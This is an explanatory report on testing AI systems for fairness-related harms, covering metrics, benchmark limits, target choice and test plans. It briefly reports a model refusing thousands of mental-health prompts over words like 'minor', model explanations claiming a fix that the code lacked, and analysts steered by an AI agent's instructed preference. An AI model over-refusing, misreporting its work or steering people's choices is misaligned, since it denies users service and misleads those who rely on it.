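# Real-world testing of AI systems for fairness-related harms, from design to release

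## Fairness-related harms and the kinds of test that can find them

A fairness-related harm is a harm from an AI system that falls more heavily on some groups than on others. The groups may differ by sex, age, ethnicity, disability or a combination of these, and the system may be anything from a risk score in a benefits office to a chatbot. Real-world testing, in the broad sense, means looking for such harms under conditions that approach or match the system's actual use. Testers usually begin with artificial cases, which are inexpensive and harm nobody, then move towards real staff, real applicants and finally real decisions.

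Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for comparing how systems treat groups, defines unfairness by its impact on people rather than by cause or intent. This suits testers because counting how many women and how many men got an interview is much easier than finding the cause of a difference. Prejudiced records, too few examples of some group and a poor design choice often occur together, and it can be hard to tell which of them caused the harm.

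### Three types of harm

A system causes allocation harm when it unfairly denies a group an opportunity, resource or service, or gives the group less of it. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's manual for its own developers, gives the example of a hiring model that systematically picks more men than women with similar CVs because it learned from the records of a company whose employees were mostly men.

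A system causes quality-of-service harm when it works less well for one group than for another, even if nobody is refused anything. For example, a voice recognition system trained mainly on male voices may fail to understand women's instructions.

Representational harm lies in the output itself, when it stereotypes, demeans or erases a group, whether or not anyone loses a resource. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, describe image tagging systems that systematically label pictures of female doctors "nurse". The label harms the standing of women as a group, so in their view it affects all women, not only those in the pictures.

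The distinction between allocation harms and representational harms dates from 2017. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) credits Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach with first discussing allocation harms in machine learning. Crawford brought both types to a wider audience in 2017 in her keynote "The Trouble with Bias", which Gizmodo reported. A later list from Microsoft added quality of service. *AI Fairness Checklist* (Madaio et al.) names five types: unfair allocation, unequal quality of service, stereotyping, denigration, and over- or underrepresentation. The last three are all forms of representational harm, so allocation, quality of service and representation are enough here.

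The types of harm overlap. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) points out that a system's racial stereotype is a representational harm even if no lender acts on it, and that it also causes an allocation harm if it leads a lender to turn applicants away. Allocation and quality-of-service harms are even harder to separate. Amsterdam's handbook classifies a recruiting model that wrongly rejects older applicants under quality of service, although those applicants also lose a job opportunity, which is an allocation harm. Testers need not settle such cases if the test records both the errors and who lost what.

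The types of harm call for different evidence. In its internal Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft (2022) requires teams to set numerical targets before release for two of them. For quality of service, a team documents any minimum performance level that every group must reach and the largest acceptable gap between groups. For allocation, it documents the largest acceptable difference in the rates at which groups receive the resource. For stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs, Microsoft asks only for an evaluation plan and recommends deliberate attempts to provoke bad output. The absence of a number is understandable, because Katzman and colleagues sorted the existing ways of measuring fairness in image tagging into five families and found that each could serve for any of the four types of representational harm they had identified. A reader therefore cannot tell from a score alone which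 harm it was meant to measure, and someone has to look at the output and judge it.

### Four measures of unequal treatment

Testers check for allocation harms, and for many quality-of-service harms, by comparing rates across groups. In an invented example, a system flags benefit applications for investigation, and two groups have 100 applicants each. A mistake that warrants investigation is actually present in 40 of the applications from group A and 20 of those from group B.

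| | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | | 100 | 100 |
| Should be flagged | | 40 | 20 |
| Rightly flagged | | 36 | 18 |
| Missed | | 4 | 2 |
| Should not be flagged | | 60 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | | 12 | 6 |
| Selection rate | all flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 48/100 = 48% | 24/100 = 24% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 12/100 = 12% | 6/100 = 6% |
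| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ those who should not be flagged | 12/60 = 20% | 6/80 = 7.5% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 12/48 = 25% | 6/24 = 25% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the system selects or flags, rightly or not. The other three measures all count the people the system flagged by mistake and differ only in the denominator. The false positive share is a group's overall burden of mistaken investigations. The false positive rate is the risk that an applicant who has done nothing wrong will be flagged. The false discovery rate is the share of the files investigators receive from a group that were flagged by mistake and so waste time.

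This system has the same false discovery rate for both groups, since a quarter of its flags are wrong in each. But a blameless applicant in group A is more than two and a half times as likely to be investigated as one in group B. The system can therefore be correctly described as even-handed by its false discovery rate and badly skewed by its false positive rate.

No adjustment will make all four measures equal across the two groups. If 12 people in each group were wrongly flagged, the false positive shares would be equal but the false positive rates would not. The rate divides 12 by the number of people who should not be flagged, which is 60 in group A and 80 in group B, giving 20% and 15%. The rates would differ for any equal number of wrongly flagged people except zero. A system that never flagged anyone wrongly would have equal false positive shares and rates, and could also select equally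 from both groups, but it would then miss a larger proportion of the real mistakes in group A.

Trying to repair one gap shows how the trouble moves around. To bring group B's false positive rate up to 20%, the operators could lower the score at which the system flags its members. In the best case the system now catches the two mistakes it used to miss, along with ten more blameless applicants. Group B then has 36 flagged people, 16 of them wrongly. The false positive rates match. But the false discovery rate in group B has risen to 44%, against 25% in group A, and its false positive share to 16%, against 12%. (Lowering group A's rate instead would shift the gaps elsewhere, and would probably let more real mistakes through.)

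Alexandra Chouldechova put the conflict into a general form in 2017, in an identity that, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, holds for any classifier:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, FDR is the false discovery rate, p is the group's true rate (the share who should be flagged), and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of those people whom the system misses. In the table, both groups have a false negative rate of 10% and a false discovery rate of 25%. Only p differs on the right-hand side, so the false positive rates must differ too.

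The identity grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica criticised it because its false positive and false negative rates differed between Black and white people. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning roughly that a given score carried the same risk whatever the person's race. According to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Northpointe demonstrated this. The two sides had chosen incompatible measures. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined seven common fairness measures and found no combination of more than three that can be satisfied at once.

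Someone has to choose which errors to measure, and the choice depends on which errors harm people. When a system flags people for something burdensome, such as an investigation, the test should count those it wrongly flags. Amsterdam chose the false positive share for its welfare application model, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. When a system selects people for a benefit, such as a subsidy, the test should count those it wrongly passes over.

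The available data also limit which measures a test can calculate. The false discovery rate requires follow-up only on the people the system flagged, and the false positive share requires that plus the size of each group. The false positive rate requires knowing how many of the unflagged people were blameless too, so a test cannot calculate it if staff never look into unflagged applications.

### Who tests, and at what stage

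In their checklist, Madaio et al. divide the life of a system into six stages: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. Three stages are enough for placing tests, namely design, development and release. During design, a team decides what the system is for, whom it will affect and what gap between groups would be unacceptable. During development, the team builds, configures and tries out the system. At release, the system enters ordinary use and monitoring replaces testing. The checklist includes user testing during development even for a system that already meets its fairness criteria, because people may run into harms that the criteria do not cover. It also includes the option of abandoning the system at every stage.

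Two kinds of organisation share this work, which the EU AI Act calls providers and deployers. *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a hospital that recruits nurses with it is a deployer. A city that builds a system for its own benefits office is both. The division affects what each can test, because the company can inspect the model but has no applicants, while the hospital has applicants but may know very little about the model.

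### The tests, in order of closeness to use

The nurse-recruitment tool can serve to show the whole sequence.

A laboratory benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a standard score, run on a model outside any particular use. The company might check how often the language model inside its tool prefers a stereotyped sentence to a neutral one. Benchmarks are cheap, repeatable and useful for comparing models, but they don't test the tool in a hospital. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that researchers rarely benchmark the real-world disparities that generated text produces, and accepts performance differences between groups as a proxy because tests for them are easier to build.

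In a matched-case test, testers run the tool as the hospital will use it, with the same job description, instructions and cut-off score. They submit the same CV twice, changing only a group signal such as the name. If the ranking changes and the tool otherwise gives stable answers, the name caused the change. Researchers studying image tagging have used the same idea, retaking photographs with props such as wigs or pairing similarly composed pictures of male and female chief executives.

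Red teaming and field tests bring in real users. In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail, for instance by asking it to summarise a career break in ways that might draw out assumptions about mothers. In a field test, participants use the system for ordinary tasks in realistic settings while observers record their experience. For example, recruiters might review made-up job applications while observers note whether they overrule the tool as readily for one group of applicants as for another. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but a field test is needed to estimate how often it happens in normal use.

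A silent trial adds real cases. The tool ranks the hospital's applicants as they apply, including those with foreign diplomas or oddly formatted CVs, but the recruiters never see the ranking and decide as they always have. The ranking therefore affects nobody, but the trial also cannot show what recruiters would have done with it.

A pilot is the first test in the sequence in which the tool's output affects actual applicants, and the first in which the tool, the staff and the applicants all influence one another. It is limited to a set time or a set place, perhaps one department for three months. Because a pilot can unfairly deny someone a job, it needs a stop rule, a condition fixed beforehand under which the hospital halts it.

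A test closer to real use is not better in every way. A pilot may reveal that the hospital interviews fewer older applicants than before without showing whether the tool, the recruiters or that season's applicants caused the change, whereas a matched-case test can isolate the effect of an applicant's date of birth. Representational harm may appear early, once people read the output, but allocation harm depends on what an organisation does with a score, so a test without decisions can only predict it.

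### The narrower legal term

The EU AI Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. This is narrower than the broad sense of real-world testing, which also includes benchmarks and matched-case tests on invented CVs.

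The legal term also depends on timing. Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems test them in real-world conditions before placing them on the market or putting them into service, alone or with deployers, under a set of legal conditions. A hospital that pilots a tool already on sale is therefore doing real-world testing only in the broad sense. If the company instead tries an unreleased version on the hospital's live applicants, the legal term is likely to apply as well. This matters because Article 2(8), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act, but not testing in real-world conditions.

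## Why laboratory benchmarks miss these harms

Most fairness benchmarks for language models are collections of short, artificial texts. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into two families. Counterfactual datasets contain nearly identical sentences, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" and the same sentence with "him", and the tester compares the model's response to each. Prompt-based datasets give the model a question or the start of a sentence, and the tester examines what it writes in response. Most of these datasets are only in English.

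A good result on a laboratory benchmark is some evidence about the model. But allocation harm and representational harm also depend on circumstances outside the model, and those circumstances differ between the two kinds of harm.

### From a gap in scores to a lost interview

Suppose the hospital's recruitment tool scores nurses out of 100 and marks group B two points too low. Suppose also that each group has 1,000 equally qualified applicants, whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average score is 60 for group A and 58 for group B. The number of group B applicants who lose an interview because of the error depends on the cut-off score.

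| Cut-off score | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | B's selection rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 500 | 421 | 84% |
| 80 | 23 | 14 | 61% |

The tool is equally biased in both rows, so a tester who measured the two-point gap perfectly but didn't know the cut-off could not tell which row the hospital would fall in.

A limited number of places has the same effect. If the hospital has 37 interview slots for these 2,000 people, the cut-off becomes 80, even if nobody chose that number. Applicants also compete with one another for the slots, so if a tool scores group B accurately but overrates group A, people in group B can still lose interviews.

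The mix of applicants matters because a two-point penalty only hurts people near the cutoff. If nearly all of group B's applicants are experienced nurses who score in the nineties, the penalty hardly affects them. If many of them hold foreign diplomas that the tool misreads, the real gap may be far larger than the gap measured in any test without such diplomas. The harm also depends on how recruiters use the scores. Some will reread every borderline CV and undo much of the damage, while others will open only the CVs at the top of the list and leave the gap unchanged.

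Most benchmarks measure something less direct than the two-point gap, such as whether the model associates nurses with women. The tester then has to guess how that association affects a ranking of nurses.

### Audience, context and repetition

Representational harm depends on who reads the output, in what setting and how often, and it can occur even when the system applies no cut-off. One bedtime story about a female nurse is harmless, and many nurses are women. But a story app that makes nearly every nurse a woman and nearly every surgeon a man, night after night, may teach a child that some jobs are for women and others are for men, even though no single story would fail a test.

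Benchmarks can capture repetition because they add up results over many items. But those items are sentences that researchers wrote, whereas a child hears whatever one product produces in response to one family's requests. The same tendency could also skew the typical customers that a design team invents with a language model, which could influence whose needs the product serves.

Context can reverse the meaning of a word. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of blocklists, which filter out offensive words wherever they occur. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves. A blocklist removes their posts too, which helps erase the group it was supposed to protect.

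### Do benchmark scores predict bias in use?

In 2020, before today's chatbots, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems used to represent words. A popular bias test measured, for example, whether "she" was closer than "he" to the names of certain occupations. They compared the test's scores, in English and Spanish, with the bias of two applications built on the same embeddings, one for detecting hate speech and one for working out whom a pronoun refers to. The scores did not correlate with the applications' bias, as they reported in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. Later studies largely agreed, according to *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025).

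A test of what a model writes might be a better guide to these harms than a test of its internal numbers. Lum and colleagues examined this for one kind of bias, the association between gender and occupation. They compared a sentence-completion test from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, with three writing tasks modelled on common uses: bedtime stories, sketches of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English. All the tests covered the same 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men.

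| | Benchmark item | Realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "nurse is" | "Write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a nurse", then the opening "Once upon a time" |
| Output | The next word | A whole story |
| What the researchers counted | The probability of a male word (such as "he" or "boy") against that of a female word | The share of stories in which most gendered pronouns were male, against the share in which most were female |

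They generated 30 or 64 texts for each occupation, depending on the model, and summarised every test in three ways. Write m for the male share in an occupation and f for the female share:

- Neutrality is the average of |m − f|, the distance from an even split.
- Skew is the average of m − f, which is positive if the model favours men overall.
- Stereotype is the average of s − a, where s is the share that matches the occupation's actual majority and a is the share that goes against it.

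The three scores can differ sharply for the same model. A model that makes every character a woman gets the worst possible neutrality score (1) and an extreme skew (−1), but its stereotype score is 0 because it goes against the stereotype in half of the occupations. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1 on both neutrality and stereotype but has no skew.

The comparison with the benchmark covered seven of the study's nine models: three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The other two were left out because their providers did not make next-word probabilities available. If the benchmark were a good proxy for the writing tasks, it would rank the models in roughly the same order. Lum and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests give the same order, −1 if they give opposite orders, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.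 The nine correlations, one for each pairing of three measures with three tasks, ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12.

A buyer mostly wants to know which model to choose. Among the three Llama-2 models, the middle size had the best benchmark result on every measure. But it was the least biased in only three of the nine comparisons with writing tasks, as often as a model picked at random would be on average. Among all seven models, the one with the best benchmark result was never the least biased on the corresponding writing task.

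Someone picking blindly among seven models would miss nine times in a row about a quarter of the time, so nine misses out of nine are consistent with chance. With only seven models, a rank correlation also has to reach nearly 0.8 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a modest link between benchmark results and results in use. Lum and colleagues claim only that there is not yet evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as reliable proxies. That seems right, and it leaves anyone who wants to use a benchmark as a proxy to show that it is a reliable one.

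An earlier version of the study, by Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), took its stereotype measure from a second benchmark, WinoBias, which tests how a model resolves pronouns in sentences about occupations. It reached much the same result with the same seven models. When the researchers reworded the prompts to make ten versions of each test for the Llama-2 models, the results varied more between versions of the benchmark than between versions of any one writing task.

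Results on the realistic tasks were barely correlated with each other. Across all nine models, the average correlation was 0.04 between stories and customer sketches, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between sketches and exercises. A company therefore cannot replace the benchmark with one well-made realistic test, because a model that writes balanced stories may still write lopsided exercises.

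The study is limited to gender, which it treats as binary, and to models that are now several generations old. The researchers simulated the realistic tasks, writing the prompts themselves and drawing on media reports of how people use chatbots. They did not measure any effect on children, designers or language learners. They warn that an English teacher should test models for the intended use rather than choose one based on the study's exercises.

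They also see some value in short benchmarks for studying the model itself, because longer prompts can fail to reveal what its word probabilities would show. A benchmark that poorly predicts how a model treats gender and occupation in bedtime stories may still predict its behavior in other uses.

### Benchmarks built around applications

One response is to build benchmarks from tasks that resemble real applications. For *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on twelve datasets from nine fields, which they weighted by how much damage a biased output could do. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health count three times; education, recommendations and translation count twice; and news summaries and general chatbots count once. Each model gets a score from 0 to 1 on each dataset, where higher is fairer, and a weighted average gives its total out of 100. Claude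 4 Sonnet scored highest, at 60.7, and Llama 3.1 8B lowest, at 41.6.

A buyer can learn more from the individual scores than from the totals. The first column below comes from BBQ, a widely used benchmark of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers from a model. The collection includes BBQ under general chatbots. The bottom row gives the rank correlation between BBQ and each of three applications, calculated from the published scores.

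| Model | BBQ | Recruitment | Education | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
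| Correlation with BBQ | | 0.83 | 0.08 | −0.70 |

Among the other eleven datasets, recruitment has the highest correlation with BBQ and law the lowest. The recruitment result supports the use of benchmarks and is in some tension with the results of Lum and colleagues. But it comes mostly from the gap between the three small Llama models and the rest. Among the five larger models the correlation is only 0.24, so BBQ might help a hospital rule out weak models but would be of little use for choosing among those that remain. BOLD, another general benchmark in the collection, hardly correlates with recruitment (0.09).

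Fairness scores can be misleading. In the law column, the Llama models look fairest largely because they are bad at the task. They scored between 12% and 25% on a standard accuracy measure, against 46% to 60% for the commercial models, and a model that is wrong about nearly everyone cannot treat groups very differently. In one mental health dataset, Llama 3.2 3B refused to answer more than 6,200 prompts, and Mekky and colleagues recorded the empty answers as low fairness. Words such as "minor" and "teenager" triggered some of the refusals. That would be a quality-of-service harm to young people, which is different from a biased assessment.

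Weighting the twelve scores by severity has little effect on the ranking of models. A plain average gives the same order, except that two pairs of close neighbours are swapped. Mekky and colleagues report a larger change in order, but the figures in their "unweighted" column are the BBQ scores, not averages.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) designed *AgentFairBench* to measure models' actions instead of their statements. They wrote profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, and gave each profile six names in turn, each suggesting a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model had to give a score and decide whether to advance the applicant, approve the loan or escalate the case. Some instructions asked for an immediate decision, while others asked the model to reason first, to imagine a panel discussion or to indicate whether it needed more information. Four models, three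 of them versions of Claude, made 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026.

Only four of the 34 combinations of model, field and instruction showed a consistent difference between groups, and all four were in hiring. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was small, from 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. White men's names scored lowest, contrary to what such studies usually find. The design was likely to detect large effects but could easily have missed moderate ones.

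In one of the four combinations, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of the applications with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The first rate is 77% of the second, which is below the four-fifths mark that American regulators use as a rough warning sign of discrimination in hiring. A gap of less than three points in scores therefore accompanied a gap of nearly fifteen points in selection rates. The test used only 24 hiring profiles, all invented, so the results are weak evidence about any real employer. But they show that the size of a score gap is a poor predictor of the size of an allocation gap, even before a hospital adds its own cut-off.

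Morla and colleagues also caught an error of their own that other testers could easily repeat. A model gives slightly different scores when it is given the same input twice, so a gap between groups has to exceed this noise to indicate bias. In an early draft, they divided the spread across six groups by the difference between two repeated runs and mistook the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, further apart than two random numbers are. For six groups and normally distributed noise, this alone gives a ratio of 2.25, which accounts for nearly all of the 2.4 they found.

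Despite its name, the benchmark only partly tests agents. Each decision is a single reply from a model, with no consequences. The model never has to choose 37 people out of 2,000, and no recruiter reads its verdict. The researchers also did not run a question-and-answer benchmark on the same models, so they could not show whether models that give even-handed answers still make uneven decisions. The sparse profiles may also partly explain their null results, since they cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which anti-bias instructions stopped working once hiring prompts included realistic detail.

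### Flaws in the test items, and why practitioners write their own

A benchmark with faulty items can fail even at its own narrow purpose. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined several well-known fairness datasets and found many faults. *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) summarises these faults, which in some datasets included typing errors, missing words and groups that cannot sensibly be compared. Some paired sentences differed in more than one respect, so a tester could not tell which difference the model reacted to. Other items confused race with culture or nationality.

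Even with the typing errors corrected, it would still be unclear what the score measures. Truong and colleagues argue that designers often choose a dataset and a formula for a broad idea such as "unfairness" without first defining what they want to measure. Stereotypes, for example, can be flattering, neutral or insulting, and a test that reliably detects the insulting ones may miss most of the others. Two benchmarks can therefore give conflicting results for the same model even if neither contains a mistake.

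In the summer of 2024, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluated language-model systems for representational harm. Half worked at large technology companies. Most knew of published datasets and tools, but no more than two used any single one. All 12 had rejected published datasets or tools because they did not fit their system closely enough. One needed tests for workplace situations and found only tests for casual chat. Another examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many of its texts merely contained gendered words.

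Several participants did not know what to do with a result. One said that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide at what point it becomes a problem. Half of the group were uneasy about any public benchmark because its items may have been in a model's training data, in which case the model would score well without being any fairer. There were also practical obstacles. Some teams could not use a dataset because of its licence or could not send customers' data to an outside tool, and some had no time to search for existing tests.

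A few of the reasons should worry anyone who relies on a company's own testing. Some practitioners gave low priority to measuring harms they did not know how to fix. According to *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier report on the same interviews, two of the 12 practitioners felt less commercial incentive to measure representational harms than other kinds. Some said they had colleagues who thought modern models produce demeaning text too rarely to be worth checking for.

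These interviews cannot show how common such problems are. The researchers cold-emailed 73 people and got one interview, so most participants came through other channels, such as professional contacts. People who had struggled with published tests were probably also more willing to talk. But the complaints about poor fit are what one would expect if representational harm depends on audience and context.

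One participant's organisation wanted a small set of tests in the style of software engineering, "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". Benchmarks suit this use because fixed test items can show quickly and consistently whether a new model version or a changed instruction has made something worse. The tests do not have to predict harm in a hospital or a nursery. Fixed test items are also cheap to run. A full run of AgentFairBench, with 1,080 decisions, costs about $2.20 on the smallest Claude model tested. A team that writes its own cases and keeps them private also avoids the worry that the model was trained on them, although it still has to decide which 30 failures matter where people will use the system.

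## At the design stage: deciding what to test and how large a test must be

A team that waits for its results before deciding which failures matter can usually find some measure by which its system passes. The benefits system described earlier was fair by one measure but badly skewed by another. The team should choose its measures during design, when nobody has a result to defend, and record its choices in a dated test plan.

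The plan below is for the nurse-recruitment tool at a hospital that receives 2,000 applications a year and interviews about a fifth of applicants.

| Entry | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| Decision and intended use | Recruiters use the ranking to choose whom to interview for nursing posts. They do not use it to reject anyone automatically. |
| Who could be harmed, and how | Older applicants and those with foreign diplomas could lose interviews. Nurses returning from a career break could get demeaning summaries. |
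| Target | A supervisor's structured rating after a year in the job, not whether past recruiters liked the CV |
| Baseline process | Recruiters reading CVs without the tool, with last year's selection rate for each group |
| Fairness measure, and why | The selection rate among applicants who meet the written requirements, because the main harm is a lost interview |
| Tolerated gap | No group's rate below four-fifths of the highest group's, and no gap wider than under the baseline process |
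| Stop rules | Halt the pilot if a group's selection rate falls to half the usual rate, or at once if a demeaning summary reaches a recruiter. |
| Who may halt the project | The director of nursing, by name, without needing the consent of whoever bought the tool |

The first entry has to be narrow. If the hospital later lets the tool reject applicants automatically, that is a new decision with new harms and needs its own plan. For the second entry, the checklist by Madaio et al. covers everyone the system affects, including people who don't use it or didn't choose it. It covers the benefits each group can expect as well as the harms, and whether the system should exist at all.

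The company that sells the tool can draft the first three entries, but the hospital has to supply most of the rest.

### How a wrong target spoils the later tests

A model can only learn to predict something that has been recorded, so designers pick a recorded quantity, the target, to stand in for what they want to know. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why they need a stand-in. Sometimes nobody can observe the true outcome, as with crimes that never come to light. In other cases someone could measure it but nobody has, as with a detailed assessment of each patient's health. In the second case, a team can pay for better data.

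Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented the best-known failure of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. The hospital they studied automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider it for those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year, which seems reasonable because sicker people usually cost more.

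The scores were fair when judged against costs, since Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions because they received less care. A model that predicted costs accurately therefore had to underestimate Black patients' needs.

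To estimate the damage, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The abstract's wording can suggest that these are the percentages of Black patients who would get help, which they are not.)

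They also trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Target | Share of all medical costs these patients accounted for | Black share of these patients |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

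Choosing the third target instead of the first nearly doubles the Black share, though all three could seem sensible in a design meeting.

Later tests would probably have missed the problem. A silent trial that checked the scores against the following year's costs would have found them accurate for both groups. A matched-case test that changed only the patient's recorded race would have found no difference, because race was not one of the model's inputs. Human review did not help much either. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

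The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with health, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

A team can look for this fault before building anything by comparing its target with an independent measure of what it cares about. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision tools before use, sets three conditions for that measure. The measure must not depend on the target or on the data used to construct the target, it must be one a clinician can defend as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the model's data pipeline. Using the target to check itself is a common mistake. If the verdict changes when the team switches measures, *RISED* treats this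 as a reason to obtain a better measure, not as an automatic stop.

The comparison can be fairly small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for choosing the least biased target and applies it to the same three candidates, using 1,024 patients. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) offers another check, on whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome and not something else. Failing this check suggests that the team has framed the problem wrongly, whatever the fairness tests show.

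### When past decisions shaped the records

Even a well-chosen target can mislead if earlier decisions changed the outcomes. Suppose a child-welfare agency wants to predict which families are likely to be reported again if it does nothing. Groups A and B contain similar families, whose risk of a new report is 40% without help and 10% with it. The agency used to help 80% of the families in group A and 20% of those in group B, so its records will show new reports for 16% of group A and 34% of group B. A model trained on all these records will rate group A as less than half as risky as group B, and the agency may then withdraw help from families in group A who need it just as much.

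The usual fix is to train the model only on families who received no help. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the agency's decision and the outcome, and if some families of every kind went without help. The hospital's target has a similar weakness. Only the nurses it hired have a supervisor's rating, and recruiters may have hired them for qualities that don't appear on a CV. The ratings can also reflect supervisors' biases.

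Teams increasingly leave this modelling to AI, which makes the plan's wording more important. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for settings where past decisions had affected the outcomes. Without a hint, the six models tested in August 2026 never handled the problem correctly in child welfare or health care. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare answers and 2% of health-care answers. Both groups did better in employment, where the older models handled it correctly in 20% of answers and the newer ones in 78%.

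When the request spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of the answers were right. For the newer models, a plain description of the intervention and the intended use was nearly always enough, and a test plan already contains both. Reading the model's explanation is not a sufficient check, because in 57% of the newer models' unprompted child-welfare answers, the text mentioned the problem but the code did not solve it. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

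### Baseline, measure and tolerated gap

The process that the tool replaces may also have been unfair. If recruiters on their own interviewed 20% of younger applicants and 12% of older ones, a tool that selects 20% of younger applicants and 16% of older ones is an improvement. If they interviewed both groups at the same rate, the same tool creates a gap. The hospital should measure the baseline before the tool arrives, since recruiters who have seen its rankings may start to read CVs differently. The plan also needs a separate limit on the gap, because a tool can improve on a bad baseline and still leave a gap that is unacceptable.

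As in Amsterdam's welfare model, the fairness measure should count the error that hurts people, which for the hospital is rejecting a suitable nurse. The hospital will never learn how the applicants it rejected would have performed, but it can instead use the selection rate among applicants who meet the written requirements, provided those requirements are fair. If they include a domestic diploma for no good reason, this measure won't show that everyone trained abroad was excluded.

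The tolerated gap between groups is a judgement about how much unequal harm is acceptable, so no formula can determine it. Testers should specify in the plan whether the limit is a ratio or a difference in percentage points, because the two can give different results. Selection rates of 15% and 20% are five points apart, and so are rates of 55% and 60%. But 15% is 75% of 20%, while 55% is about 92% of 60%, so only the first pair breaks the four-fifths limit.

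### Stop rules and the power to halt

A stop rule based on rates needs a minimum number of people. Suppose the tool treats everyone equally and selects 20% of applicants, and 25 members of a small group have applied. There is about a 10% probability that it will select two or fewer of them by chance, which is less than half the usual rate. Checking every week makes a false alarm more likely. The hospital may accept that because a short, unnecessary pause is less serious than people losing jobs to an undetected harm. Rules about severe single events, such as a demeaning summary, need no minimum.

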